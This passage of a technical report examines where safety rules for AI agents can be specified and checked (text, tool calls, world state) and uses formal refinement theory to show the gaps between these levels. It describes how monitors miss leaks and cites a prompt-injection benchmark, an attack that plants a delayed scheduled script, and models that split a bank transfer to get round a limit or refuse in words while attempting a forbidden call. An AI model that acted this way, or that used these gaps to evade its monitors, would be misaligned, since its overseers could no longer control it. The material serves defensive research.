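# At Which Level Should Safety Specifications for AI Agents Be Written: Text, Tool Calls or World State

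## The levels at which an agent's behaviour can be observed

An AI agent is a language model placed in a program that carries out the actions the model requests and feeds the results back to it. Agents write software, serve customers and send email, and some of their mistakes are hard to undo, so the people who deploy them write safety rules, such as a rule that no confidential file may leave the company. Such a rule can refer to the text the model generates, to tool calls or to world state. Tool calls are structured requests to run a named function with given arguments. World state is the contents of the files, databases, accounts and devices that the agent can change. The requests that running programs make to the operating system form another level, between tool calls and world state.

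The choice of level matters because one run can satisfy a rule at one level and break its counterpart at another. For example, an employee tells an agent to email a confidential slide deck to the launch team, an internal group whose address belongs to the company. The agent does exactly as asked, but the deck leaves the company because a colleague had added an outside consultant's private address to the group's membership list some months earlier.

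### From tokens to effects

The agent's step begins with tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model generates one after another. In this run they make up a sentence to the employee and a request to send the email. A monitor at this point (for now, any program that watches the run) can read every word and can still stop everything, because nothing outside the model has changed. Many deployments put a guard model here, a second model that screens the output of the first. *NOMOS* (2026) points out that such filters govern what an agent says and leave what it does to other mechanisms. The text of this run contains the group's name but not the list of its members.

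Next, a parser has to find the tool call in the text. vLLM's *Tool Calling*, the documentation of an open-source program for running language models, lists more than twenty parsers because model families write their calls differently. Some use JSON (a standard format for structured data), some use a Python list, and some put the call between special tags. Developers can switch on strict mode, which restricts generation to the format that the tool's developer declared. Without it, if the model is free to choose whether to call a tool, the parser extracts calls from raw text and the arguments may be malformed. One of vLLM's parsers accepts JSON inside an ordinary code block as a call, while a parser that looks for special tags would ignore the same text. A text monitor that searches for dangerous calls therefore has to identify calls in the same way as the parser in use.

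The parser outputs a record with a function name and arguments. The sample email function in OpenAI's *Function calling* guide takes two arguments, an address and a body. The application, not the model, then runs its own code with those arguments and returns the output to the model. A monitor placed between the parser and the application's code can refuse the call before it has any effect. It can see the exact arguments and, if it keeps a history, all earlier calls and results, but not what the function will do when it runs.

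An application cannot always block a tool call before it runs. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tools, such as web search and code execution, that run on Anthropic's servers. Execution has usually finished by the time the application receives the record, so a monitor inside the application can read the call but not block it.

A single tool call can also perform more than one action. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that tracks who may read the data an agent handles, and tests it on a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside party in one call. A monitor that checks only what the agent has read so far allows this, because the reading happens inside the call. APPA blocks it by consulting a declaration, written in advance, of what the tool reads, so the protection depends on the quality of that declaration.

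The tool is an ordinary program that asks the operating system to open the deck and connect to the mail server. A kernel monitor watches such requests from inside the operating system. It can record and often block them, whichever tool made them, but the requests reveal little about their purpose. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool call that runs a script, which appears at this level as a shell process writing to a file. The email run would appear as one file read and one connection to the company's own mail server, much like any other email sent that day.

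Finally the mail server looks up the group and delivers a copy to each member, including the consultant. The outcome the rule was meant to prevent occurs only at this step. A monitor that inspects world state can detect the delivery whatever text or calls led to it, but only after it has happened, and it misses attempts that fail. Kravchenko and colleagues score their experiments by world state, so an unsafe email counts even if the program crashes afterwards, but a blocked one does not. Some effects occur after the agent has finished. *AgentLoupe* (2026) describes an attack in which the agent writes a script and a scheduler entry, then exits. An hour later the system's scheduler runs the script, which opens a connection for the attacker. An inspection at the end of the agent's run would find the two new files but no connection.

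### Traces, properties and monitors

In formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves things about programs, a *trace* is the sequence of events in one run, as seen at one level. At the level of tool calls, the trace of the email run has two events, reading the deck and sending it to the group. At the level of world state, it is a series of snapshots, first with the deck in one folder, then with copies in, say, nine mailboxes, one of them outside the company. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000), an early analysis of what monitors can enforce, allows the events to be single actions, larger steps, program states or pairs of state and action, and the same mathematics applies to each. Practical systems sometimes mix these kinds of event. *AutoSpec* (2026), a method for learning safety rules, records events before an action, after an action and at a change of state in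 one trace.

A *trace property* is a set of allowed traces. A system satisfies it when every trace the system can produce is in the set. For example, "The agent eventually confirms to the employee that the email went out" is a trace property whose allowed traces are all those that contain a confirmation.

A *safety property* is narrower than the everyday word suggests. It is a trace property whose violation shows at some finite point in the run and cannot be repaired later. In symbols, a set *P* of traces is a safety property if

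for every trace σ ∉ *P* there is a number *i* such that, for every continuation τ, σ[..*i*]τ ∉ *P*,

where σ[..*i*] stands for the first *i* events of σ. Schneider's example is a rule against sending a message after reading a file. Once a send follows a read, no later event can bring the trace back into the set. The confirmation rule fails the test, since a run without a confirmation may still produce one. Add a deadline and it passes: if the agent must confirm within five minutes, then a violation at minute five is permanent.

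Small changes of wording affect the rule about the deck in a similar way. "No outside mailbox ever holds a copy" is a safety property, but "No outside mailbox holds a copy when the run ends" is not, because the agent could send the deck and then delete the copy, perhaps after the consultant has read it.

A *specification* is the written rule, whether a sentence in a company handbook or a line of policy code. A *monitor* is a program that watches a run at some level and reports or blocks violations of a specification. One example is a wrapper around the email function that blocks every email to an outside address.

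Schneider proved that a monitor which only watches the steps of a run, and halts the run before a forbidden one, can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates the events a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can only observe clock ticks, so it cannot enforce the five-minute deadline by halting the agent, because time would still pass and no confirmation would be sent. Another of the paper's examples is the assignment of roles and permissions to users, which is similar to adding a member to a mail group. The agent's monitor may detect the new member without being able to prevent the addition. It can still block the next email to the group, but if new members can read old messages, adding the consultant a week after the email breaks the rule through an event the monitor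 cannot block.

### Writing, checking and enforcing

The phrase "a tool-call rule" conflates three choices: the level at which someone writes the rule, the level from which a monitor takes events or data to decide whether a run complies, and the level at which something intervenes. These levels are often the same, but they can differ, and any one of the choices can be wrong while the other two are right.

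A safety check can fail at the first step, writing the specification, because even a flawless checker enforces the wrong rule if that rule was mistranslated into formal language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38 studies and found specification to be the bottleneck. On one benchmark, language models preserved the meaning in only 24.8% to 34.2% of their translations from plain language into a formal planning language.

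Enforcement can fail even when the policy decision is correct. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) studies systems in which an operator writes a policy once, a central component decides each case, and another component applies the decision. This second component is usually a wrapper in the agent's code, a gateway in front of the tools, a web proxy on the agent's network path, or a hook that a coding agent runs before each call. Although the policy is the same in all four, the component applying it may forward a denied call, block an allowed one or record nothing.

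For the slide deck, it makes sense to separate the three choices. The company writes the rule about the world, checks it by looking up the group in its directory, and enforces it by refusing the email call. Published systems already do this. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) enforces rules at the tool boundary but lets the check depend on external state, so an otherwise authorized call may still have to wait for a decision. APPA lets a company register a trusted directory lookup. In one of its 20 test tasks, which resembles the slide-deck case, the agent has to share a project document with a steering committee's mailing list and then with the finance department's list. The right answer depends on who may read the document and who belongs to each list, and an email call contains neither piece of information. Past events can matter as much as current membership.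 *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the example of a call that is allowed only if someone approved it earlier in the same session.

When the levels are split, the data a check consults can differ from the world the rule is about. APPA can enforce "send this announcement only once" by consulting a log of successful sends. If the email goes out but the report of success gets lost, the log has no entry, and the monitor permits a second copy. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that the rule holds in the world only if the tool itself guards against duplicates or something reconciles the log with what happened. A directory lookup can similarly go out of date if somebody adds a member between the lookup and the delivery.

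### One rule in three versions

"No confidential file leaves the company" needs a separate statement at each level:

| Level | The rule | The email run |
|---|---|---|
| Generated text | The model never writes the contents of a confidential file, or an offer to send one, to anyone outside the company. | Satisfied |
| Tool calls | No email call has a confidential attachment and a recipient address outside the company's domain. | Satisfied |
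| World state | No mailbox or storage outside the company ever holds a copy of a confidential file. | Violated |

The model wrote only to an employee, and the one address in the call was internal, yet the consultant now has the deck. No attacker was involved, and a monitor for either of the first two rules would have worked correctly and reported nothing. The company could tighten the second rule to forbid attachments to any group address, but that would catch every harmless attachment sent to a group as well as this run. Schneider described the same trade-off for rules written in operating-system terms, which are too coarse to express what people want, so the rules only approximate it.

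Conversely, a violation can appear in the tool calls but not in the world state. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, built a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a ban on splitting larger sums. They gave two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, the same requests without tools, with tools but no blocking, and with tools and a block on prohibited calls. In the example they print, the model was asked to move $2,000. Without tools, it refused. With tools but no blocking, it made two transfers of $1,000, each within the limit, which broke the ban on splitting. With blocking, it tried to send the whole $2,000 and the environment stopped the call, so the record contained a forbidden call but no balance changed.

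On requests that needed some arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of runs with blocking and completed one in 41% of runs without it. Because these were separate runs, the difference between the two figures does not measure what the blocking prevented. Llama 3.1 is also far behind current models, but *Mind the GAP* (2026) found the same split between words and calls in GPT-5.2, which under some prompts refused in text while attempting the forbidden call.

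*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) defines failure in "outcome space, not text-token space", which is roughly the view that every rule should be about the state of the world. Its example is a shopping assistant that must keep its user's bank balance above the monthly cost of living, a rule that seems hard to write in any other terms. But the balance falls only when the purchase goes through, so a guardrail meant to prevent the loss still has to observe the agent's text or tool calls and predict the loss from what the agent is about to do. The paper's guardrail is trained to make this prediction.

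Two questions remain. The first is when a property that holds at one level also holds at another, and what must be true of the tools in between. Maps between the properties of the two levels answer this exactly. The second, empirical question is what people have measured at each level, from filters on text to *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026), and how much each kind of monitor missed.

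## When a property carries over from one level to another

The company with the slide deck wants to enforce a rule about the world by checking tool calls. How well this works depends on which facts about the calls determine which facts about mailboxes. In formal methods, this is a question of *refinement*. A detailed system refines a more abstract description if every behaviour of the system corresponds to a behaviour the description allows. The description is an *abstraction* because it leaves out detail, so several different runs of the system look the same in it.

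### When both levels record the same events

Suppose an engineer writes a plan for the email agent as a set of permitted call traces, and in all of them the agent reads the deck, gets approval and then sends. The running agent produces call traces too. Both sets consist of the same kind of event, so the engineer can compare them directly. The agent refines the plan if

traces(agent) ⊆ traces(plan).

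*Trace inclusion* means that every trace of the agent is also a trace of the plan. Every trace property of the plan then carries over to the agent. For example, if approval comes before the send in every trace of the plan, the same is true of every trace of the agent. The converse also holds. "Belongs to traces(plan)" is itself a trace property of the plan, so if every trace property carries over, all the agent's traces belong to traces(plan). *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* (Abate, Blanco and colleagues, 2019) starts from this equivalence.

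Under inclusion, the agent may do less than the plan allows, for example by always asking the same one of two possible approvers, but not more. If the email tool resends after a timeout and the plan contains only single sends, the agent has a trace that the plan lacks, and "never sends twice" can fail for the agent even though the plan satisfies it. The argument also considers traces one at a time, so it does not settle whether secrecy carries over, because secrecy cannot be judged from a single trace.

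The previous section's definition of a safety property comes from *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985). *Defining Liveness* also defines *liveness* properties, which any unfinished run can still satisfy, and proves that every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the agent sends the deck exactly once" combines the safety property "never twice" with the liveness property "eventually at least once". Under trace inclusion, both parts carry over if the traces are complete runs, but some methods for proving inclusion guarantee this only for the safety part.

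### Joining two different records

A call trace lists sends and a world trace lists the contents of mailboxes, so inclusion between the two sets has no useful meaning until somebody supplies a translation. Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, made this point with a register in a computer. The abstract description puts the integer −3 in the register and the detailed one puts the bits 1111100 there. Nobody can tell whether these agree without knowing how to read bits as integers. (Under one common convention the bits mean −3, and under another they mean −4.)

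Abate and colleagues translate between levels using a *trace relation*, which specifies which traces at one level can correspond to which traces at another. The notation *s* ~ *t* means that call trace *s* can correspond to world trace *t*. One call trace may correspond to many world traces, and vice versa.

The paper is about compilers, the programs that translate source code into code a machine can run. Here, the agent's call traces replace the source program's traces, and world traces replace the compiled program's traces. The tool runtime replaces the compiler. It consists of everything that turns a call into effects: the application's code, the tool and the mail server. The paper does not discuss agents, so this report is extending its results. The mathematics still applies, because the definitions assume nothing about what a trace looks like. Applying it is harder in practice, because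 a compiler's developers have definitions of both languages, but nobody has a full definition of an office mail system, and other people keep changing it while the agent works.

Applied to agents, the correctness condition is that for every world trace *t* the deployed system can produce, the agent can produce some call trace *s* with *s* ~ *t*. Everything that happens in the world must therefore correspond, under this relation, to calls the agent can make. When the relation is equality, the condition is trace inclusion.

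Once the levels differ, a property cannot carry over unchanged, because a set of call traces is not a set of world traces. Abate and colleagues define two maps between the properties of the two levels. They call the results the target guarantee and the source obligation, and the short names below follow theirs. For a call-level property *P*,

guarantee(*P*) = { *t* | some *s* with *s* ~ *t* is in *P* }.

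In words, it is the set of world traces that at least one call trace in *P* could have led to. If somebody has verified that the agent produces only call traces in *P*, this set is all that they may conclude about the world. For a world-level property *Q*,

obligation(*Q*) = { *s* | every *t* with *s* ~ *t* is in *Q* }.

This is the set of call traces that can lead only to world traces in *Q*. To guarantee *Q* in the world by reasoning only about calls, one has to prove that every call trace the agent produces is in this set.

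The two maps form a *Galois connection*, which means that guarantee(*P*) ⊆ *Q* holds exactly when *P* ⊆ obligation(*Q*). A team can therefore test whether a call-level rule *P* is strong enough for a world-level rule *Q* by translating either rule to the other's level, with the same result.

Abate and colleagues proved that the correctness condition is equivalent to each map working as described. To see why the condition makes both maps work, let *S* be the agent's set of call traces and *T* the system's set of world traces. The correctness condition is *T* ⊆ guarantee(*S*). If *S* ⊆ *P*, then guarantee(*S*) ⊆ guarantee(*P*), so *T* ⊆ guarantee(*P*). If *S* ⊆ obligation(*Q*), then guarantee(*S*) ⊆ *Q* by the Galois connection, so *T* ⊆ *Q*.

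### The email example worked through

The example is limited to runs in which the agent sends the deck once, either to a named colleague or to the launch group, to keep the sets small. The group has eight members inside the company and may also include the consultant.

| Call trace | World traces it can correspond to | Outside copy? |
|---|---|---|
| *colleague*: send the deck to a named colleague | *desk*: one copy, in the colleague's mailbox | No |
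| *group*: send the deck to the launch group | *inside*: eight copies, all in company mailboxes | No |
| | *leak*: nine copies, one in the consultant's mailbox | Yes |

The world-level rule is that no outside mailbox ever holds a copy, so *Q* = {*desk*, *inside*}. Its obligation is the set of calls that correspond only to states in *Q*. The call *colleague* is included because it corresponds only to *desk*. The call *group* is excluded because it corresponds to both *inside* and *leak*, and *leak* is not in *Q*. So obligation(*Q*) = {*colleague*}. To guarantee the world-level rule by checking only calls, the company has to ban every email of the deck to the group.

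The other direction starts from the company's call-level rule against sending confidential attachments to outside addresses. Both calls satisfy it, so *P* = {*colleague*, *group*}. Each of the three world traces has a related call in *P*, so guarantee(*P*) = {*desk*, *inside*, *leak*}, which is every outcome in the example. The company could therefore learn nothing about who has the deck from a proof that the agent obeys this rule.

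Translating *Q* to the call level and back shows that the ban excludes a harmless trace. Since obligation(*Q*) = {*colleague*}, translating back gives the guarantee of {*colleague*}, which is {*desk*}. This set is smaller than *Q* because it omits *inside*, the harmless group email.

Suppose the agent tries to send a confidential file to the group 100 times, and on 3 of those occasions the group has an outside member. The calls look identical, so a monitor with access only to the calls cannot distinguish the 3 leaks from the rest. Allowing every call misses all 3 leaks, while blocking every call results in 97 needless blocks. Blocking half at random would give 1.5 misses and 48.5 needless blocks on average. Blocking everything is the better choice if a leak is more than about 32 times as bad as a needless block (97 divided by 3). Better analysis of the calls would not improve this trade-off,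 because they contain nothing that separates the leaks from the other calls.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy close to blocking everything. Its system checks each tool call against rules written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. In tests on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, sessions had permission to read but not to write, so the system blocked harmful and harmless writes alike. Across five Qwen models of up to 27 billion parameters, the success rate of direct prompt-injection attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. The success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. It did not change in the telecom part of the benchmark, where ordinary tasks need no writes.

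The directory lookup described earlier removes the dilemma. Once the monitor records the lookup result with the call, the call trace *group* splits into *group with no outside member*, which corresponds only to *inside*, and *group with an outside member*, which corresponds only to *leak*. Now obligation(*Q*) contains *colleague* and *group with no outside member*, and the guarantee of that set is {*desk*, *inside*}, which is exactly *Q*. On the invented counts, the monitor blocks 3 emails and allows 97, with no misses or needless blocks, as long as the membership does not change between the lookup and the delivery.

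Before LEANGUARD decides on a call, a trusted component takes a snapshot of the backend (the system that holds the orders and accounts), marks it with a revision, and derives from it the facts needed to apply the rules. The model cannot supply those facts, so an injected note that the customer has already approved does not affect the decision. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, the unguarded agents executed at least 33 calls that the Lean rules forbid, and the guarded agents executed none. A language model acting as judge still flagged 5.6% of the guarded runs for breaking the benchmark's written policy, compared with 9.7% of the unguarded ones. The judge makes mistakes, but some violations are expected to remain because Sankar and colleagues formalized only the part of the policy that a check on tool calls can enforce.

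### When calls are enough

The example generalizes. A monitor can check a world-level rule *Q* exactly from call traces if and only if

there are no *s*, *t* and *t*′ with *s* ~ *t*, *s* ~ *t*′, *t* ∈ *Q* and *t*′ ∉ *Q*.

That is, no call trace corresponds to both a safe and an unsafe outcome. If one did, the monitor would have to give the same verdict on both outcomes and would be wrong about one of them. If none does, the monitor can accept a run exactly when its call trace is in obligation(*Q*). Every accepted run is safe by definition, and every rejected run has at least one unsafe possible outcome, so all its possible outcomes are unsafe. (This assumes that each pair in the relation can really occur. With a relation that includes impossible outcomes, the test may fail on paper although the calls are sufficient in practice.)

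Whether a property carries over depends on both the rule and the record, so the same log of calls may be enough to check one rule but not another. A log that cannot establish who received the deck is still enough to check "the agent asks for approval before it sends", if the approval request is itself a call. Some experiments deliberately make the record insufficient. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) builds each test task as two simulated worlds that differ in one fact relevant to policy, such as whether somebody has given an approval, and replays the same script of actions in both. Acting without checking can then comply with the policy in one world and violate it in the other, and no monitor that reads only the script could distinguish the two cases.

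Runtime verification, the study of monitors that watch running systems, derives the same condition from what an observer can know. In *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) gives a monitor three verdicts. It outputs "true" if the rule holds in every run compatible with its observations, "false" if the rule fails in every such run, and "?" otherwise. For a finished call trace, "true" means that the trace is in obligation(*Q*). The group email gets a "?". This third verdict is useful in deployment because the monitor can hold the call and look up the missing fact instead of guessing.

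It also matters when an error becomes visible. In one of Bollig's examples, a hidden error never changes anything the observer can see, so runs with and without it look identical. In another, a visible signal always follows the error, but there is no limit on how long it takes to appear. An email tool that returns the list of mailboxes it delivered to resembles the second case, except that the wait is short. Once the result is in the trace, the monitor can determine whether the consultant got the deck and report the leak exactly, but it is too late to prevent it. A monitor that has to block calls needs the condition to hold for the trace before the call runs.

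Abate and colleagues warn that either map between levels may turn a safety property into another kind of property. Suppose the mail server holds each message until the agent's session closes, and the agent can withdraw a held message. "No outside mailbox ever holds a copy" is a safety property of the world. But if the call trace does not record the session closing, the obligation becomes "the agent eventually withdraws every message to an outside address". Like the rule about confirming to the employee, this is not a safety property, so halting the agent cannot enforce it. Halting might even close the session and release the mail. The company would have to forbid such messages from the start, which would also block runs in which the agent would have withdrawn them in time.

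For some rules the obligation is empty, and no restriction on the agent's calls can guarantee that the rule holds. One of the compilers that Abate and colleagues discuss produces programs that may run out of memory at any moment, which never happens in source traces. If *Q* excludes running out of memory, every source trace corresponds to some trace outside *Q*, so obligation(*Q*) is the empty set. "The mail server never runs out of disk space" is a similar rule for an agent. Even an agent that sends nothing cannot ensure it, because other people's mail also fills the disk.

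Unrestricted tools cause a milder version of the problem. After certain errors in a C program, the compiled program may do anything, and Abate and colleagues model this by relating a source trace that ends in such an error to every possible continuation. Proving that the compiled program never performs a dangerous operation that the source language lacks, such as writing to the hard drive, then requires proving that the error never occurs. A tool that runs any shell command has a similar effect on an agent's call traces. If the monitor cannot work out what a command will do, almost any change to the files could follow, so the obligation for a rule about files excludes the call. Sankar and colleagues follow this policy. On DTap, 13% of the calls that LEANGUARD stopped in attack runs used tools whose effects it could not model, including general shell commands. A sandbox, an isolated environment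 that limits which files, processes and networks a program can reach, makes such calls easier to permit because it removes world traces from the relation.

Detail can be lost in the other direction too. Abate and colleagues describe a source language that can send a nested group of numbers in one action and a target language that has to send them one by one. A rule that a given number is never sent carries over intact, but a rule against a particular nesting becomes trivial because the target trace has no record of nesting. The ban on splitting payments in Yu, Carroll and Bentley's simulated bank has the same weakness if it is checked only by comparing balances before and after the run. The tool calls record whether the agent made one transfer of $2,000 or two of $1,000, but the balances are the same in both cases.

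### Proving the match one step at a time

The correctness condition quantifies over all traces, and a system of any size has too many to list. The standard remedy is *forward simulation*, which replaces reasoning about whole runs with reasoning about single steps. Lynch and Vaandrager (1995), in *Forward and Backward Simulations*, define it as a relation *f* between the states of the detailed system and the states of the description, with two conditions:

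1. Every starting state of the system has a related starting state in the description.
2. If the system steps from state *c* to state *c*′, and *d* is any state of the description related to *c*, then the description can move from *d* to some *d*′ related to *c*′, by zero or more steps that show the same visible events.

Trace inclusion follows by induction on the steps of a run. The description starts in a matching state, and the second condition guarantees a matching move for each step, so the description produces the same visible trace.

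For example, the description of an email tool might have one visible event, the mail server accepting a message, and allow it once per message. The real tool copies the message to an outbox, connects to the server, transmits the message, waits for an acknowledgement and transmits again if none arrives. The proof relates a state of the tool to a state of the description when the server has accepted the same messages in both. Copying to the outbox changes nothing visible, so the description stays in the same state. When the server accepts the message, the description takes its one step. If the acknowledgement is then lost, the tool transmits again and the server accepts a second copy. The description doesn't allow a second acceptance, so the proof fails at the step that causes the duplicate. If the server is changed to discard messages whose identifiers it has already seen, the second transmission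 has no visible effect and the proof succeeds.

When the levels record different events, the events have to be matched across levels by a relation rather than by equality. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) use a forward simulation with such a relation for an agent framework, assuming that every outside effect passes through the interface they model.

Lynch and Vaandrager prove that trace inclusion guarantees a forward simulation if the description is deterministic, but not in general. The simulation can fail when the description makes a choice earlier than the real system does. Suppose the description fixes the list of recipients at the moment of the call, while the real mail server works out the list at delivery. The two can produce the same visible traces, but forward simulation fails because the description has already fixed one list after the call, and the server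 may still deliver to another.

Abadi and Lamport met this problem with *refinement mappings*, the special case in which a function assigns each detailed state a single abstract state. They solved it by adding bookkeeping variables to the detailed system without changing its visible behaviour. A history variable records past events, and a prophecy variable predicts future choices, such as the recipients the server will find. Under some technical conditions on the two specifications, a mapping can always be found this way. But prophecy variables exist only for proofs, and a monitor that has to decide at the time of the call cannot use one. A correct refinement proof therefore does not by itself show that a monitor has the information it needs.

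Forward simulation also doesn't guarantee full trace inclusion when runs can go on forever. Derrick, Doherty and colleagues (2021) describe two program threads that each try to add to a shared number and keep interrupting one another, so neither ever finishes. The description's state stays the same during each of these internal steps, and the simulation conditions hold, even though both additions always finish in the description. A tool that retries forever would violate "the agent eventually confirms to the employee" in the same way. Derrick and colleagues fix the method by assigning each system state a measure that must decrease whenever the system takes a step and the description's state stays the same, and that cannot decrease forever.

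In compiler research, "forward simulation" often means a proof that matches every step of the source program with steps of the compiled one. This is usually easier than matching compiled steps to source steps, but on its own it shows only that the compiled program can do what the source program does, not that it can do nothing else. Abate and colleagues explain how to convert such a proof into one for the reverse direction when the compiled program is deterministic and the source program accepts every input, with an extra condition if the relation merges different inputs. Ordinary tests of tools have the same limitation. If an agent calls the email function in a test and the message arrives, the test confirms the documented effect but does not show whether the tool also copies the message to an outside archive.

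### When the relation does not describe the real system

The relation has been accurate so far. The group email was a problem because one call had two possible outcomes, which the company can see from the relation before the agent sends anything. An inaccurate relation is harder to notice, because every calculation based on it may still be done correctly.

Suppose the engineer wrote the relation when the launch group had only internal members, and so paired the call *group* only with *inside*. Then obligation(*Q*) = {*colleague*, *group*}, no call has mixed outcomes, and the condition for exact checking holds. The monitor allows all 100 group emails, and 3 of them leak. The maps and the monitor contain no errors, but the correctness condition fails because the system can produce the world trace *leak* and no call trace corresponds to it.

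An overly broad relation is safer but can be worthless. Abate and colleagues point out that if every call trace corresponds to every world trace, the correctness condition holds for every compiler. Under the maps, the guarantee of any satisfiable call-level rule is then the set of all world traces, which rules nothing out. Abate and colleagues also give a less obvious example, a relation that pairs two traces whenever some program produces one before compilation and the other after. This too makes every compiler correct, because it defines correct behaviour as whatever the compiler does. A team could make this mistake by building its relation from logs of which outcomes followed which calls, then citing the same logs as evidence that the tools behave correctly.

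Sankar and colleagues state the corresponding assumptions behind their guarantee. The snapshots must reflect the real state of the backend, and every call that matters must pass through the monitor. A proof about the rules cannot establish either assumption. The evidence has to come from the tools' code, from control over who else can change the data, and from comparing calls with what happened in the world.

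Such comparisons can need many runs. If each group email has an independent 3% chance of reaching an outside member, a team that checks the mailboxes after 20 emails has a 54% chance of finding no such email. The team would have to check 99 emails to bring that chance below 5%.

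## Secrecy and other properties that refinement can break

Unlike the rules discussed so far, secrecy cannot be judged one run at a time. Suppose an agent schedules deliveries for a company and tells an outside courier "morning" or "afternoon". Either answer is harmless in itself. But if the agent gives every customer with unpaid bills an afternoon slot, the courier can work out who is behind on payments. No single message shows this, so a reviewer has to compare runs for different customers to detect it.

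*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines such rules in general terms. A trace property is a set of allowed traces, while a *hyperproperty* is a set of allowed systems, each represented by the set of all its traces. A system with trace set *T* satisfies the hyperproperty **H** when *T* ∈ **H**. Hyperproperties can also describe requirements unrelated to security, such as "the average response time over all runs is below one second". This is a hyperproperty because a slow run is acceptable if enough other runs are fast.

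*Noninterference* is the hyperproperty that the secret input makes no difference to what an outsider sees. For systems that make free choices, one standard version requires that

for all *t*₁, *t*₂ ∈ *T* there is a *t*₃ ∈ *T* with secret(*t*₃) = secret(*t*₁) and public(*t*₃) = public(*t*₂).

Whatever the outsider sees, then, every value of the secret remains possible.

### One secret bit

The smallest example is a system that holds a secret bit and outputs one bit. Write a trace as a pair, secret first and output second. The abstract system may output 0 or 1 freely, so its traces are

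*A* = {(0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1)}.

It satisfies noninterference, since both outputs can occur with both secrets. Now a programmer refines it into a system that always outputs the secret:

*R* = {(0,0), (1,1)}.

*R* is a subset of *A*, so the refinement is correct and *R* satisfies every trace property that *A* satisfies. But anyone who sees *R*'s output knows the secret. Noninterference fails because it requires a trace with the secret of (0,0) and the output of (1,1), and the refinement removed that trace, (0,1). A different refinement, which always outputs 0, has the traces (0,0) and (1,0), and its output doesn't reveal the secret.

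Refinement can break secrecy, a problem usually called the *refinement paradox*. Jaeger and Hardin (2009) suggest in *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* that "paradox" may be an overstatement. Refinement compares what two systems output, whereas confidentiality restricts how a system arrives at its output.

The logical form of a rule shows whether refinement could break it. Lamport and Schneider (2021), in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, point out that a hyperproperty survives refinement if it uses only conditions of the form "for all runs". Removing runs cannot falsify such a condition. The version of noninterference above also requires that a certain run exist, and refinement can remove that run.

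One repair is therefore to demand something stronger. *Observational determinism* requires any two runs with the same public inputs to have the same public outputs. Finkbeiner and Hahn (2016), in *Deciding Hyperproperties*, write it as a formula over two runs π and π′:

∀π ∀π′. □(*I*<sub>π</sub> = *I*<sub>π′</sub>) → □(*O*<sub>π</sub> = *O*<sub>π′</sub>),

where □ means "at every step", *I* stands for the observable inputs and *O* for the observable outputs. Both quantifiers are "for all", so refinement preserves the property. The price is that it forbids all visible randomness. The system *A* already fails it, and so would an agent that words the same harmless email differently on two days.

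Jaeger and Hardin consider a related remedy, a specification so complete that it leaves the programmer no choices, and call it impractical. This remedy also fails when the program represents data differently from the specification. If the specification returns a set of names and the program returns a list, the programmer has to choose an order, and that choice can depend on a secret.

### A correct stack that loses secrecy

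Free choices can also enter through the timing of threads, the parts of a program that run at the same time, where they are harder to notice. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (Attiya and Enea, 2019) gives an example in which three threads share a stack, a store that returns the most recently added item first. Two of the threads add and remove items and record what they removed in public variables. The third adds an item and then reads a secret bit. A scheduler chooses which thread runs next and can use everything that has happened so far to make that choice.

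With an *atomic* stack, where each operation happens in a single step, no scheduler can force a public variable to equal the secret. By the time the program reads the secret, either the removals are over, or the third thread's item is already on the stack and restricts what they can return. Attiya and Enea replace the atomic stack with a published concurrent one, in which a removal first finds the top of the stack and later searches downwards for an item. This implementation is correct in the usual sense, because the atomic stack could also give every result it gives. But a removal can now be half finished when the program reads the secret, so the scheduler can let the secret influence how the removal ends. With some schedulers, the public variable always equals the secret.

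Their repair, *strong observational refinement*, requires that for every scheduler of the implementation, there is a scheduler of the abstract object under which the program produces exactly the same set of observations. Ordinary refinement only requires that each observation be possible under some scheduler. Attiya and Enea proved that, for finite traces, the stronger condition is equivalent to the existence of a forward simulation, the step-by-step matching described in the previous section. This makes sense because a forward simulation must match each step without using later ones, so it cannot depend on a decision that the implementation has postponed.

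If runs can go on forever, the simulation must also satisfy the progress condition of Derrick and colleagues. They left open whether strong observational refinement always implies a simulation of this kind.

Strong refinement would not protect the secret in the one-bit system, though. A forward simulation from *R* to *A* exists, since *A* can copy whatever *R* outputs. Strong refinement preserves only secrecy that holds however the free choices turn out, and *A* never had that because it can make its choice by copying the secret. The designer has to prove this stronger form of secrecy for the abstract system first.

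*Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) builds the security policy into the refinement proof. The proof must pair implementation states with abstract states so that two implementation states look alike to a given party exactly when their abstract partners do. It must also map each implementation step either to an abstract step by the same party or to nothing, and no party may notice a step that maps to nothing. The policy can permit controlled release of information. For example, it can let information pass from one thread to a second and from the second to a third, but never directly from the first to the third.

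Sun and colleagues applied the method to a sealed-bid auction and to message passing in ARINC 653, a safety standard for operating systems that keep programs apart. In ARINC 653, they found that two unintended channels known from the single-core version of the standard also exist in the multicore version. In one, the sender learns whether the receiver's queue is full. This design passes a refinement proof that compares only the queued messages. They proved a revised design secure and report that the extra requirements added little work to the proofs. Their model excludes timing and assumes that scheduling does not depend on secrets.

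### When the lower level shows more

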